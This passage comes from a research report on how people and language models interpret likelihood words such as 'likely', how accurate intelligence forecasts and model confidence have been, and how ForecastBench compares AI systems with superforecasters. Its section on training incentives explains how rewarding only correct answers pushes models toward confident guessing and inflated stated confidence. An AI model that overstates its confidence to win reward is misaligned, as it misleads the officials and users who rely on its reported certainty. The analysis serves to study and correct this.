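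The studies also measured agreement differently. Tang and colleagues counted the phrases on which models and people differed by a statistically detectable amount, including "probable", where the gap between GPT-3.5 and people was only 5 points. Petridis and colleagues compared averages across the whole scale, where a gap of that size looks minor. Their pooled human benchmark was also broader than a single survey.

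The prompts also differed. Tang and colleagues asked each model for its own estimate of the event's probability, so an answer could mix the meaning of "probably" with the model's prior assumptions about film festivals or rain. Petridis and colleagues avoided this mixing by asking only about the expressions.

For an agency, the size of the gap between how models and people interpret a word matters more than whether a statistical test can detect it. Both studies found that models assign "likely" a higher probability than people do. For GPT-4, the difference was 15 percentage points, more than half the width of the official US band for the word.

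### How the rest of the sentence changes the reading

A likelihood term in a report usually expresses someone else's view, and a model should pass on that view whether or not its own training supports it. Belem and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", asking for the probability Sonia had in mind rather than the model's own estimate. One version used statements nobody could check, such as how many pets someone's boss has. Another used statements that were plainly true or false, such as a claim about the capital of Peru.

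Sonia's "unlikely" should mean the same whether the statement she is judging is true or false. But the six models that best matched people gave numbers 7 points lower, on average, when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was about 50 points. People showed a much smaller gap. In a further test with 400 statements, nine of the ten models showed significant gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

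The researchers also gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each describing scientists who thought a finding "probable", and neither of the headlines it wrote kept that word. When the finding was that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When the finding was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible" link, a caution that readers may welcome.

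An intelligence summary could go wrong in the same way. If a source calls a coup "probable" and most of the model's training text describes the government as stable, the model might report the coup as "possible". The analyst would then underestimate the source's certainty. This would be most likely with surprising reports, which may matter most. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes experiments in which people also gave the same phrase a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe.

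Belem and colleagues ran these tests in 2024, and no one appears to have tested the effect on newer models since. Petridis and colleagues deliberately excluded any statement that a model might treat as true or false, so their results do not show whether the effect persists.

Tang and colleagues changed the subject and the language of the sentences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied their answers less when the subject was "he" or "she", and for some phrases they gave the same number for every sentence. Kejriwal's article attributes this to a change from "he" to "she", but the 2024 paper found almost no difference between the two pronouns. It is also unclear whether pronouns caused the effect, because the gendered sentences described personal habits, such as taking the bus to work, while the neutral ones ranged from art exhibitions to military airfields.

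Switching from English to Chinese changed the median probability for "highly likely" by 10 points in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For "we doubt", the median changed by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. Translation may explain much of this larger change, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". Belem and colleagues point out that people may also use such phrases differently in the two languages. Tang and colleagues had no survey of Chinese speakers for comparison, so their results do not show that the models misread Chinese.

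### Giving a model a number and asking for a word

Choosing a likelihood term is closer to what a model does when it drafts a judgment. Tang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 sets of 20 measurements, such as heights, and asking how likely another measurement was to fall within a certain range. GPT-4 had to pick a term from a short list. In half of the 360 questions, the list ran from "almost certainly" through "likely", "maybe" and "unlikely" to "almost certainly not".

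GPT-4 did better than random guessing on every measure but was far from reliable. Its near-perfect score on one measure was misleading. That measure checked that its terms never moved in the wrong direction as the researchers shifted the boundary of the range step by step, and GPT-4 often passed by giving the same term every time. Telling it to calculate the probability first helped it choose the term that matched the data but did not significantly improve its other scores.

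The scoring used bands that GPT-4 had not seen. In one question, 12 of the 20 heights were below 99, so the estimated chance was 60%. The researchers counted "maybe" as the correct answer, which they defined as 41–61%. Under ICD 203, 60% is "likely", which they would have marked wrong. A low score therefore partly reflects disagreement about where the bands should be.

Petridis and colleagues avoided that problem by testing each model against itself. They gave it a numerical probability, asked for a word or phrase to describe it, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. The round-trip error is the gap between the two numbers. They repeated the test 150 times per model.

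Some error is unavoidable because a limited vocabulary cannot distinguish every number. If a model divides the scale into k equal bands and always returns the midpoint, its average error is a quarter of a band's width, or 25/k points. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, so its minimum possible average error was about 1.7 points.

The same method gives an average error of about 4.7 percentage points for ICD 203, assuming that the writer always chooses the official term, the reader always takes the midpoint of its band, and the probabilities are spread evenly from 1% to 99%.

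| Translator | Average round-trip error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| perfect use of the ICD 203 table (calculated) | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| always answering 50 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

GPT-5.5's own choice of phrases thus preserved about as much information as perfect use of the official table would. Four small models did worse than a model that always answered 50, so an agency that wants to run a small model on its own computers should test its round-trip error first. However, a low round-trip error shows only that a model uses and interprets phrases consistently. A model that always used "likely" for 80% and always read it back as 80% would have no error, but a human reader would still take the word to mean 65%.

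### Whether a model's hedges follow its own confidence

The researchers supplied the probability in the round-trip test, but a model writing an assessment has to supply its own, so it is less clear what the word should match. Researchers can compare the word with the percentage the model writes when asked, how often it repeats an answer over several attempts, or the probability it calculates internally for each possible answer before it writes one.

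Duan and colleagues compared the hedges in models' answers with whether the answers were right. For GPT-4o's answers to science exam questions, they fitted a score to each phrase so that the scores predicted correct answers as well as possible. "I think" scored 0.71 and "very likely" only 0.36, although people read "very likely" as much stronger. The scores are fitted weights, not rates of correct answers, and those for rare phrases may be unreliable. But the results suggest that a model can rank likelihood terms correctly when asked what they mean and still not follow that ranking when it answers questions.

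The results also varied by subject. Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's hedges according to the meanings people give them. On science questions, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than two standard statistical methods did. On school mathematics problems, the scores did worse than chance, meaning GPT-4o tended to use stronger wording for wrong answers than for right ones.

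Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found a similar loss in going from a model's internal probabilities to its wording. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities matched actual accuracy best. Hedges, converted to numbers using native speakers' readings, did worse, and the percentages the models wrote did worst. On open questions, where the internal figure mainly reflects how fluent the text is, hedges did slightly better than internal probabilities. The study covered only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and larger models generally did better, so the results may overstate the problem for the strongest systems.

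None of these studies gave a model the ICD 203 table and checked whether it kept to the official bands. This is a gap in the evidence, since an agency would presumably put the table in the model's instructions. The closest study is *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which matches a model's confidence to hedges using bands based on how people interpret the hedges.

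An agency could also have the model write a number and use software to choose the matching term and print its range, so that 78% would become "likely (55–80%)". This would guarantee the right term for the stated number, but it would not correct a wrong number. Wintle's experiment suggests that printing the range would also help readers.

### How people read a model's hedges

Readers respond to more than the likelihood term. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with explanations the models had written, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Participants overestimated that chance when they saw the models' ordinary explanations.

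The researchers then varied how long and how hedged the explanations were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. This is a particular risk with language models, which can easily produce a page of supporting argument. An official may take a long justification as a sign of thorough work, which it often is when a person has written it.

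When the researchers matched the wording to the models' internal confidence, using uncertain wording for low confidence and firm wording for high confidence, people's estimates came closer to the models' actual accuracy. People also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The participants were members of the public judging answers to trivia and exam questions, so the experiment does not show how an experienced official would respond to a forecast. It does show that hedges can give readers useful information when they are based on something reliable.

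Language also affects how readers interpret hedged answers. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer conveyed. Even in English, the ranges were 23 points wide on average. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than most other speakers did, while Japanese speakers read less into the strongest ones. These differences are tentative because each language had only seven to ten readers, but allies who share translated assessments have reason to check whether they hold.

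Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how people rely on models that use such phrases. Bilingual participants saw a hard geography question and the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. The researchers had found that models hedge more in Japanese than in English, but the same participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedging.

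Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely most on answers with no marker of confidence, even more than on answers that express certainty, and that models seldom add such markers unless asked. Readers may therefore trust a model's draft more if it states without qualification that a country has chemical weapons than if it describes this as "almost certain".

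## How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

Even if an official reads "likely" exactly as the analyst meant it, the word is of little use unless the events that analysts call likely usually happen. Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they do not know how accurate they are or in which direction they err. The best evidence comes from a roughly decade-long Canadian research programme, a few US studies and a large survey of officials. Their findings differ on whether forecasters are overconfident or underconfident.

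### Scoring a forecast made in words

A forecast such as "The border is likely to reopen" can't be scored because it has no deadline and it is unclear whether opening one lane for trucks would count. A scorer first has to turn it into a question with a definite answer, such as "Will civilians be able to cross at the northern gate before 1 July?", and then replace "likely" with a number. After the deadline, someone, preferably a person who hasn't seen the forecast, decides whether the event happened.

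Suppose a report calls five events likely: the president will survive a confidence vote, a ceasefire will hold through March, the central bank will devalue, the opposition will boycott local elections, and the border will reopen. The first four happen, but the border stays closed. If each forecast is treated as 67.5%, the midpoint of the US band for "likely", the squared error is 0.325², or 0.106, for each event that happened and 0.675², or 0.456, for the border. The Brier score is the average of the five squared errors, 0.176.

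Now suppose the two sides exchanged fire twice in March, and a stricter scorer rules that the ceasefire did not hold.

| "Likely" taken as | Brier score if four of five happened | Brier score if three of five happened |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| 67.5% | 0.176 | 0.246 |
| 75% | 0.163 | 0.263 |

The analyst scores best at 75% if four events happened and at 60% if three did. With three, 75% scores worse than answering 50% every time. In every row, the ruling on the ceasefire changes the score more than the choice between 60% and 75% does. Five forecasts are also too few to judge anyone. Even if each event had a 67.5% chance, three or fewer would happen about half the time.

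### The Canadian audits

Scorers don't have to guess what probability an analyst meant if the analyst writes it down as a number. Alan Barnes introduced scores out of ten in the Middle East and Africa Division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, where fifteen analysts gave each of their forecasts one of nine values between 0 and 10. The scores stayed in the internal versions of reports, and the finished versions expressed probability only in words.

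Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011. One gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes, mostly of separate forecasts. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both judged.

The analysts did very well. They put 94% of the forecasts on the correct side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074. That score can be split into three parts:

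Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The uncertainty term, 0.240, is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall frequency of the events. The analysts removed about three-quarters of it by distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The last term corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

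Most of that gap came from underconfidence. The correction that fitted best moved forecasts of 75% to about 90%, and forecasts of 25% to about 10%. It reduced the typical gap to under 5 points, although Mandel and Barnes fitted and tested it on the same forecasts, which exaggerates the improvement. Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this reflects a norm of caution, since analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers.

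Later work extended the audit to forecasts without numbers. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts and converted the likelihood terms in 2,013 of them into numbers. As before, the analysts showed very good calibration and discrimination but were underconfident. The 2021 review by Mandel and Irwin confirmed that the pattern held whether or not analysts wrote down a number.

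But their review also found that accuracy falls substantially when readers supply their own meanings for the terms. The good scores therefore measure the accuracy of the probabilities the unit attached to its terms, which may differ from the probabilities a minister would infer.

### Reading probabilities out of US reports

US researchers have had to infer probabilities from published prose. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) covers 237 forecasts from fourteen documents. Twelve of the documents came from the private companies Stratfor and Jane's, and two were the declassified key judgments of National Intelligence Estimates. At least three readers, most of them with intelligence or policy experience, stated the probability that the document implied for each forecast, regardless of their own views. Other people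 who had not seen the documents then investigated whether the events had happened.

The 2007 estimate on Iraq shows how hard the forecasts were to score. One forecast was that outside actors were unlikely to be a major driver of violence there, which readers took to mean an 80–85% chance that they would not be. One rater decided that they had been a major driver and another could not tell, so the forecast counted as a bad miss. Three readers inferred probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70% from the same text about whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The raters then disagreed about whether Turkey had done so, and the forecast was not scored. The team could score 187 of the 237 forecasts.

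The forecasts were well calibrated, with an average gap of 11 points between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. But the average distance between forecast and outcome was 36 points, compared with 50 for a forecaster who always answers 50%. Lehner and colleagues attribute this mainly to writers leaving out obvious forecasts and describing likely events more often than unlikely ones. If a report contained only forecasts of 75%, and exactly three-quarters of them came true, the average distance would still be 37.5 points. Low discrimination in a published report may therefore reflect the choice of topics more than the analysts' skill.

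There is very little evidence on the accuracy of the official estimates themselves. In the 2006 estimate on terrorism, readers inferred an average probability of 79% for events that happened and 54% for events that did not. Only 26 forecasts in the Iraq estimate could be scored, and the averages were 62% and 58%, so readers could hardly have told from it which events to expect.

### Reports against a prediction market

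In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. US intelligence agencies ran one on a classified network, using points instead of money, with several hundred regular participants. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared its accuracy with that of 41 reports that expressed the consensus of analysts from several agencies. They turned 99 forecasts from the reports into market questions and asked five experienced analysts what probability the reports implied for each, with one to four of them answering each question.

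The market was more accurate than the reports, though neither was well calibrated. The market's probabilities differed from the outcome by 30 percentage points on average, and the reports' by 42.

| Probability given | Reports: share that happened | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 21% of 19 | 3% of 33 |
| 20–40% | 3% of 29 | 11% of 35 |
| 40–60% | 9% of 22 | 30% of 10 |
| 60–80% | 33% of 24 | 27% of 15 |
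| 80–100% | 60% of 5 | 100% of 6 |

Only about 18 of the 99 events happened. In hindsight, someone who answered 0% to every question would have been off by about 18 points on average, less than both the market and the reports.

Rewording might explain some of the false alarms, but it can't be the main explanation, because the reports did no better on the 28 questions that kept their loose wording. Rewording can make the predicted event narrower and therefore less likely. For example, a report may warn of widespread violence, while the question derived from it covers only a clash that kills at least 100 people within a week.

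Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and disputed the comparison. The five readers, working alone, had also made their own forecasts before opening each report. These had a Brier score of 0.194, practically the same as the market's 0.188, so the result is weak evidence for the wisdom of crowds. After reading the reports, the readers improved their own forecasts to 0.150. The probabilities they read into the reports scored worse, at 0.252, and Mandel argued that the readers' own opinions had contaminated them. The readers who forecast best also made the reports look most accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five.

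*A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (Lehner and Stastny, 2019) points out that any two forecasts of the same events tend to correlate. If someone guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies the figures from a weather site, the two lists will be similar even though the guesses did not bias the copying. Lehner and Stastny therefore compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' opinions, which could not have influenced them. The average correlation was 0.26 with other readers' opinions and 0.43 with the reader's own. By their rough estimate, bias explains about 12% of the variation in the interpretations.

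They also rejected the idea that a report contains a true number for readers to recover, because an analyst who writes "fair chance" may have had no number in mind. They instead scored the reports as readers understood them. This is reasonable, since readers act on what they understand, but it means a poor score can't be blamed on the analysts' judgment. The study is stronger evidence of unclear wording than of bad forecasting. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' interpretations differed by 50 points or more, even though they were professionals reading their own colleagues' reports.

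Mandel proposed a cleaner test, in which some analysts would answer a set of questions using the ICD 203 terms, others would answer using numbers, and market forecasts would be collected for the same questions. The results would show how much accuracy is lost by using words instead of numbers.

### Overconfidence among officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested a much larger group of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all taking courses at four defence colleges. Participants estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned current facts, but responses to a smaller set of forecasts showed the same bias, if anything more strongly.

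The participants were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and when they claimed complete certainty they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and about two-thirds of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They had useful knowledge, because statements they rated as more probable were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

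Expressing likelihood in words did not help. A random subset of answers used the likelihood terms recommended to US analysts at the time. Statements that participants called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and those with a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The error for "almost certain" is much larger, which fits a wider tendency to believe whatever statement one is shown. Friedman tested this by asking some participants, for example, for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two averages should sum to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, they summed to 110%.

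Brief training made forecasts more accurate. Before answering, some randomly chosen participants spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. They would still have scored better by answering 50% to every question. Each participant took only one survey, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts.

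### Can both results be right?

Friedman's officials gave quick answers to questions that a researcher had chosen, on subjects from all over the world. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew and largely chose how to frame their forecasts. Their managers, and often their colleagues, reviewed the forecasts. Friedman presents the survey as a measure of intuition, and careful review could plausibly turn overconfident first guesses into cautious forecasts.

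Difficulty alone does not explain the contrast. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions, but the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on them, as one would expect if caution were the cause. Review does not fully explain it either. Several agencies had reviewed the reports in the prediction-market study, yet of the events that readers thought the reports gave a 60–80% chance, only a third happened. Friedman also cites Nicholas Miller's work on 199 judgments from US estimates of nuclear proliferation. Those judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

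Overconfident and underconfident forecasts need opposite corrections. Friedman advises officials to treat a "likely" outcome as closer to 60% than to 90%, and to apply the same correction to advice they receive from others. This would have been a mistake for the Canadian forecasts, which needed to be more extreme. An agency therefore has to measure the accuracy of its own forecasts before it corrects them. It has to measure again when it changes how it produces them, because an analyst who approves a language model's "almost certain" after a quick look is working in conditions closer to Friedman's survey than to the Canadian review process.

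### What the audits leave out

The Canadian audits cover only forecasts that were clear enough to score. Of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts in the 2014 study, 372 had no numerical probability because words such as "could" and "might" were too vague to convert into one. Another 381 described the event too loosely for anyone to say whether it had happened. About a third of the forecasts were therefore excluded, compared with 44% in the 2017 study.

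Mandel and Barnes checked whether excluding forecasts with ambiguous outcomes or vague terms had inflated their results. The Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090 when they gave ambiguous outcomes partial credit, and to 0.097 when they counted vague terms as 50%. Both are still good scores, so the exclusions do not seem to hide a lack of skill. But the policymakers still received the vague forecasts, which are not much use to them because nobody can score them.

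Forecasts can also score well because the questions are easy. An analyst can build an excellent record by predicting that stable governments will survive the month. The 2017 study looked for signs of this and found none. Key judgments, which are the most important ones in a report, were as accurate as the rest, and the forecasts that analysts were surest about did not discriminate better than the others. These checks are reassuring but indirect. Having informed outsiders forecast the same events would be more convincing. Without that, the score of 0.074 can't be fairly compared with another group's, because that group's questions may have been easier or harder.

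The audits also mostly test predictions. A quarter of the judgments in the 2014 sample explained past or current events, and Mandel and Barnes did not score them. The judgment "Baghdad Has Chemical Weapons" was also about the present, so even an excellent forecasting record would not show that analysts are reliable on the kind of question that led to the US standards.

Secrecy makes these findings hard to check. Outsiders cannot read the original Canadian reports to judge the outcomes for themselves, and so few people had access to the US reports that 16 of the 99 questions had only one reader. The strongest results also come from a single division of fifteen analysts that kept unusually good records. US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data, which Friedman attributes partly to a fear of exposing analysts to excessive criticism.

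The Canadian unit's likelihood terms have earned considerable trust, provided the reader knows the numbers behind them. If anything, its analysts were underconfident. The US terms have no comparable record. The few studies of US reports are small and depend heavily on how readers interpreted the wording. None of them tests whether events that analysts call "likely", which ICD 203 defines as a 55–80% chance, happen that often.

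## How accurate language models' stated probabilities are

Mandel and Barnes needed six years of reports to score 1,514 forecasts by human analysts. A language model can answer that many questions in an afternoon, so researchers have far more data on models' probabilities than on analysts'. But most of the data on models comes from exam and trivia questions, whereas analysts mostly use likelihood terms for future events. The results also depend on how the researcher gets a probability from the model.

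### Token probabilities, written numbers and hedges

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on. For a longer answer of n tokens, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

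confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the confidence is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71.

Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be right. A model may name Lima as Peru's capital every time but be equally likely to write "Lima" or "It is Lima", so neither wording gets a high probability. The problem is worse in a drafted assessment. The token probabilities of "The ceasefire will probably hold" reflect how naturally the sentence fits its context, and nobody could work out the ceasefire's chances from them. An analyst would have to ask the model whether the ceasefire will hold and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

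A model can also write a probability when asked. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, called this a verbalized probability and distinguished it from figures calculated from token probabilities. A verbalized probability can refer directly to an event, so it suits forecasts. But the model generates "70%" in the same way as any other text, and the figure may not match how often the model is right.

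Language models use hedges such as "probably" without being asked, but researchers have to convert a hedge into a number before they can score it. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), they use human ratings of each phrase, fit a conversion to a small set of scored answers, or have a second language model judge the sentence. The conversion adds error. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared several converters with average human ratings on a 100-point scale. GPT models were typically off by 14 to 20 points, and a small model trained for the task was off by about 7.

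Users of closed commercial models can get probabilities and hedges in a model's written answers, but the companies typically do not provide token probabilities. Users can also ask the same question several times and check how often the answers agree in meaning. This often works well but multiplies the cost. An agency that wants token probabilities will usually have to run an open model on its own computers.

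### What the large comparisons found

Both teams measured calibration by sorting answers into groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of answers, is 12 points.

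Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

Tao, Dong and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. On average, hedges beat the next-best method by roughly 10% on both measures. More accurate models did not necessarily express more reliable confidence. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3 answered 67% of questions correctly, about 15 percentage points fewer than GPT-4.1, but its confidence was among the most reliable in the study. Calibration and discrimination were also almost unrelated for hedges, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

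Discrimination was over 10% better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. This is discouraging for intelligence work, which resembles history more than physics. But Duan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's hedges discriminated worse than chance on school mathematics, so the pattern may not hold for every model.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues used questions with short free-form answers from the SimpleQA, NQ-Open and PopQA datasets. They scored the hedges that models wrote when given only the question and when also told to hedge if unsure. The table gives the calibration gap, followed by the discrimination score, for five of the models on SimpleQA.

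| Model | Ordinary hedges | Requested hedges | Written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 points; 0.50 | 47 points; 0.53 | 43 points; 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48 points; 0.76 | 34 points; 0.81 | 29 points; 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 points; 0.62 | 20 points; 0.82 | 49 points; 0.49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 30 points; 0.51 | 19 points; 0.70 | 46 points; 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 points; 0.50 | 43 points; 0.57 | 68 points; 0.56 |

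The gaps are so large partly because SimpleQA is hard. GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% of the questions right, so any answer that sounds fairly sure will usually be overconfident. The differences between columns are more informative. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge cut its calibration gap by almost two-thirds, but the same request barely changed GPT-5's. Claude's hedges were much better than its numbers, while GPT-5's numbers were much better than its hedges at separating right answers from wrong ones.

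Hedges did best in the 80-model study, which seems to conflict with these results. But Tao, Dong and colleagues had instructed every model to hedge, so their result is weak evidence about the hedges in an ordinary draft. Their scoring also favoured hedges in small models, because the second model they used to judge the hedges tended to give low confidence to answers that ignored the instructions. Many of those answers were wrong, so the low ratings improved the discrimination score even when the answer contained no useful hedge.

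Token probabilities did better on free-form questions than the 80-model study would suggest. On Qwen3 235B, they separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method in all three collections, with scores of 0.68 to 0.78, but their calibration error exceeded 40 points. The probabilities were informative but needed adjusting, and an agency with enough scored answers could adjust them and make good use of them.

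Earlier research was inconsistent too. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) cites some studies that found written confidence better calibrated than token probabilities and others that found the opposite. It also reports that written confidence is worse calibrated in languages with little training text, such as Hindi and Amharic. No method is best in every case, so an agency has to test the particular model, prompt and language it plans to use.

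### Why training can encourage confident guessing

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding good answers. Suppose they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and answering "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model learns to always guess. Its stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so training does nothing to make that confidence accurate. If the graders also prefer answers that sound sure, training will push the stated confidence up.

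Deducting a point for each wrong answer would stop the guessing, since a 20% guess would then earn 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6 points. But the model would still have no reason to say "20%" rather than "90%" when it did answer. A scoring rule such as the Brier score can supply that reason. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward could be:

reward = c − (q − c)²

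When the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is:

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average score is highest when the probability it states (q) equals its chance of being right (p). If that chance is 20%, stating 90% scores −0.45 points on average, while stating 20% scores 0.04.

The first c in the formula is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Forecasts don't need this safeguard because a model that only predicts an event can't choose the outcome.

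A scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its actual probability estimates only on the questions used in training, so it cannot ensure that a model trained on trivia will be calibrated on questions about coups.

Further training can improve calibration. When Tao, Dong and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 with and without it, the trained versions had better calibration and discrimination on all three sources of probability. Letting the model reason before answering also helped, and cut the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%. The comparison did not isolate which part of the training was responsible, so it does not show that rewarding correctness alone is harmless.

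### Training a model to hedge, step by step

Tao, Yeh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate examples of suitably hedged answers, which is a simpler method than a scoring rule.

1. They had the model answer each of 200 SimpleQA questions ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They sorted the results into five confidence levels, from high to completely uncertain.
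2. They had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers to the questions at each level, such as "Ken Noda was likely 20" for moderate confidence.
3. They paired each question with 40 sentences at the level that matched Qwen3-8B's own consistency, which gave 8,000 examples.
4. They trained the model on these examples and tested it on other SimpleQA questions, and on NQ-Open, which they had not used in training.

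| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA: gap; discrimination | NQ-Open: gap; discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 78 points; 0.48 | 44 points; 0.50 |
| before training, told to hedge | 72 points; 0.66 | 41 points; 0.57 |
| after training | 76 points; 0.58 | 28 points; 0.73 |

On NQ-Open, training turned the model's stated confidence from a useless guide to which answers were right into a fairly good one. On SimpleQA, training helped much less than telling the original model to hedge. The method teaches a model to report how consistent its answers are, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to state it confidently.

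### Forecasts are a different test

The consistency of a model's answers to a repeated question is a poor guide to an event's probability, even though it works quite well on trivia. If a model is unsure of the capital of Peru, the uncertainty comes entirely from gaps in its knowledge, but even a perfectly informed forecaster would be unsure whether a ceasefire will hold through March. A model that answers "yes, it will hold" ten times out of ten may still be right to put the chance at only 70%.

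Some intelligence judgments do concern present facts, such as whether Iraq had chemical weapons. But the contents of a secret stockpile are not in a model's training text, unlike the answer to a trivia question, which probably is.

Researchers can test forecasting quickly by asking about events that have already happened, but the model may then have access to the outcome. If a model's training text runs to June, a question about a vote in March tests its memory. Telling the model to ignore what it has read does not remove the information. A model that searches the web can also find the outcome there, for example on a page first published in February and updated after the vote. Limiting searches to an archive of pages saved before the event prevents this, but the test still fails for newer models whose training text includes the outcome.

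Live questions solve both problems, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. The drawback is the wait.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, continually tests AI systems on live questions and compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and the ACLED database of armed conflict. The rest are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A new system appears on the main leaderboard after 50 days.

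The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

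"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would fall at least this far behind them by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16, so the evidence for their parity is weaker. The superforecasters' median still had the highest overall score that July, 69.3, according to Lightning Rod, a company whose own model came fourth with 67.7. Epoch AI explains that a score of 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Those two values fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which would make 69.3 and 67.7 equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.094 and 0.104.

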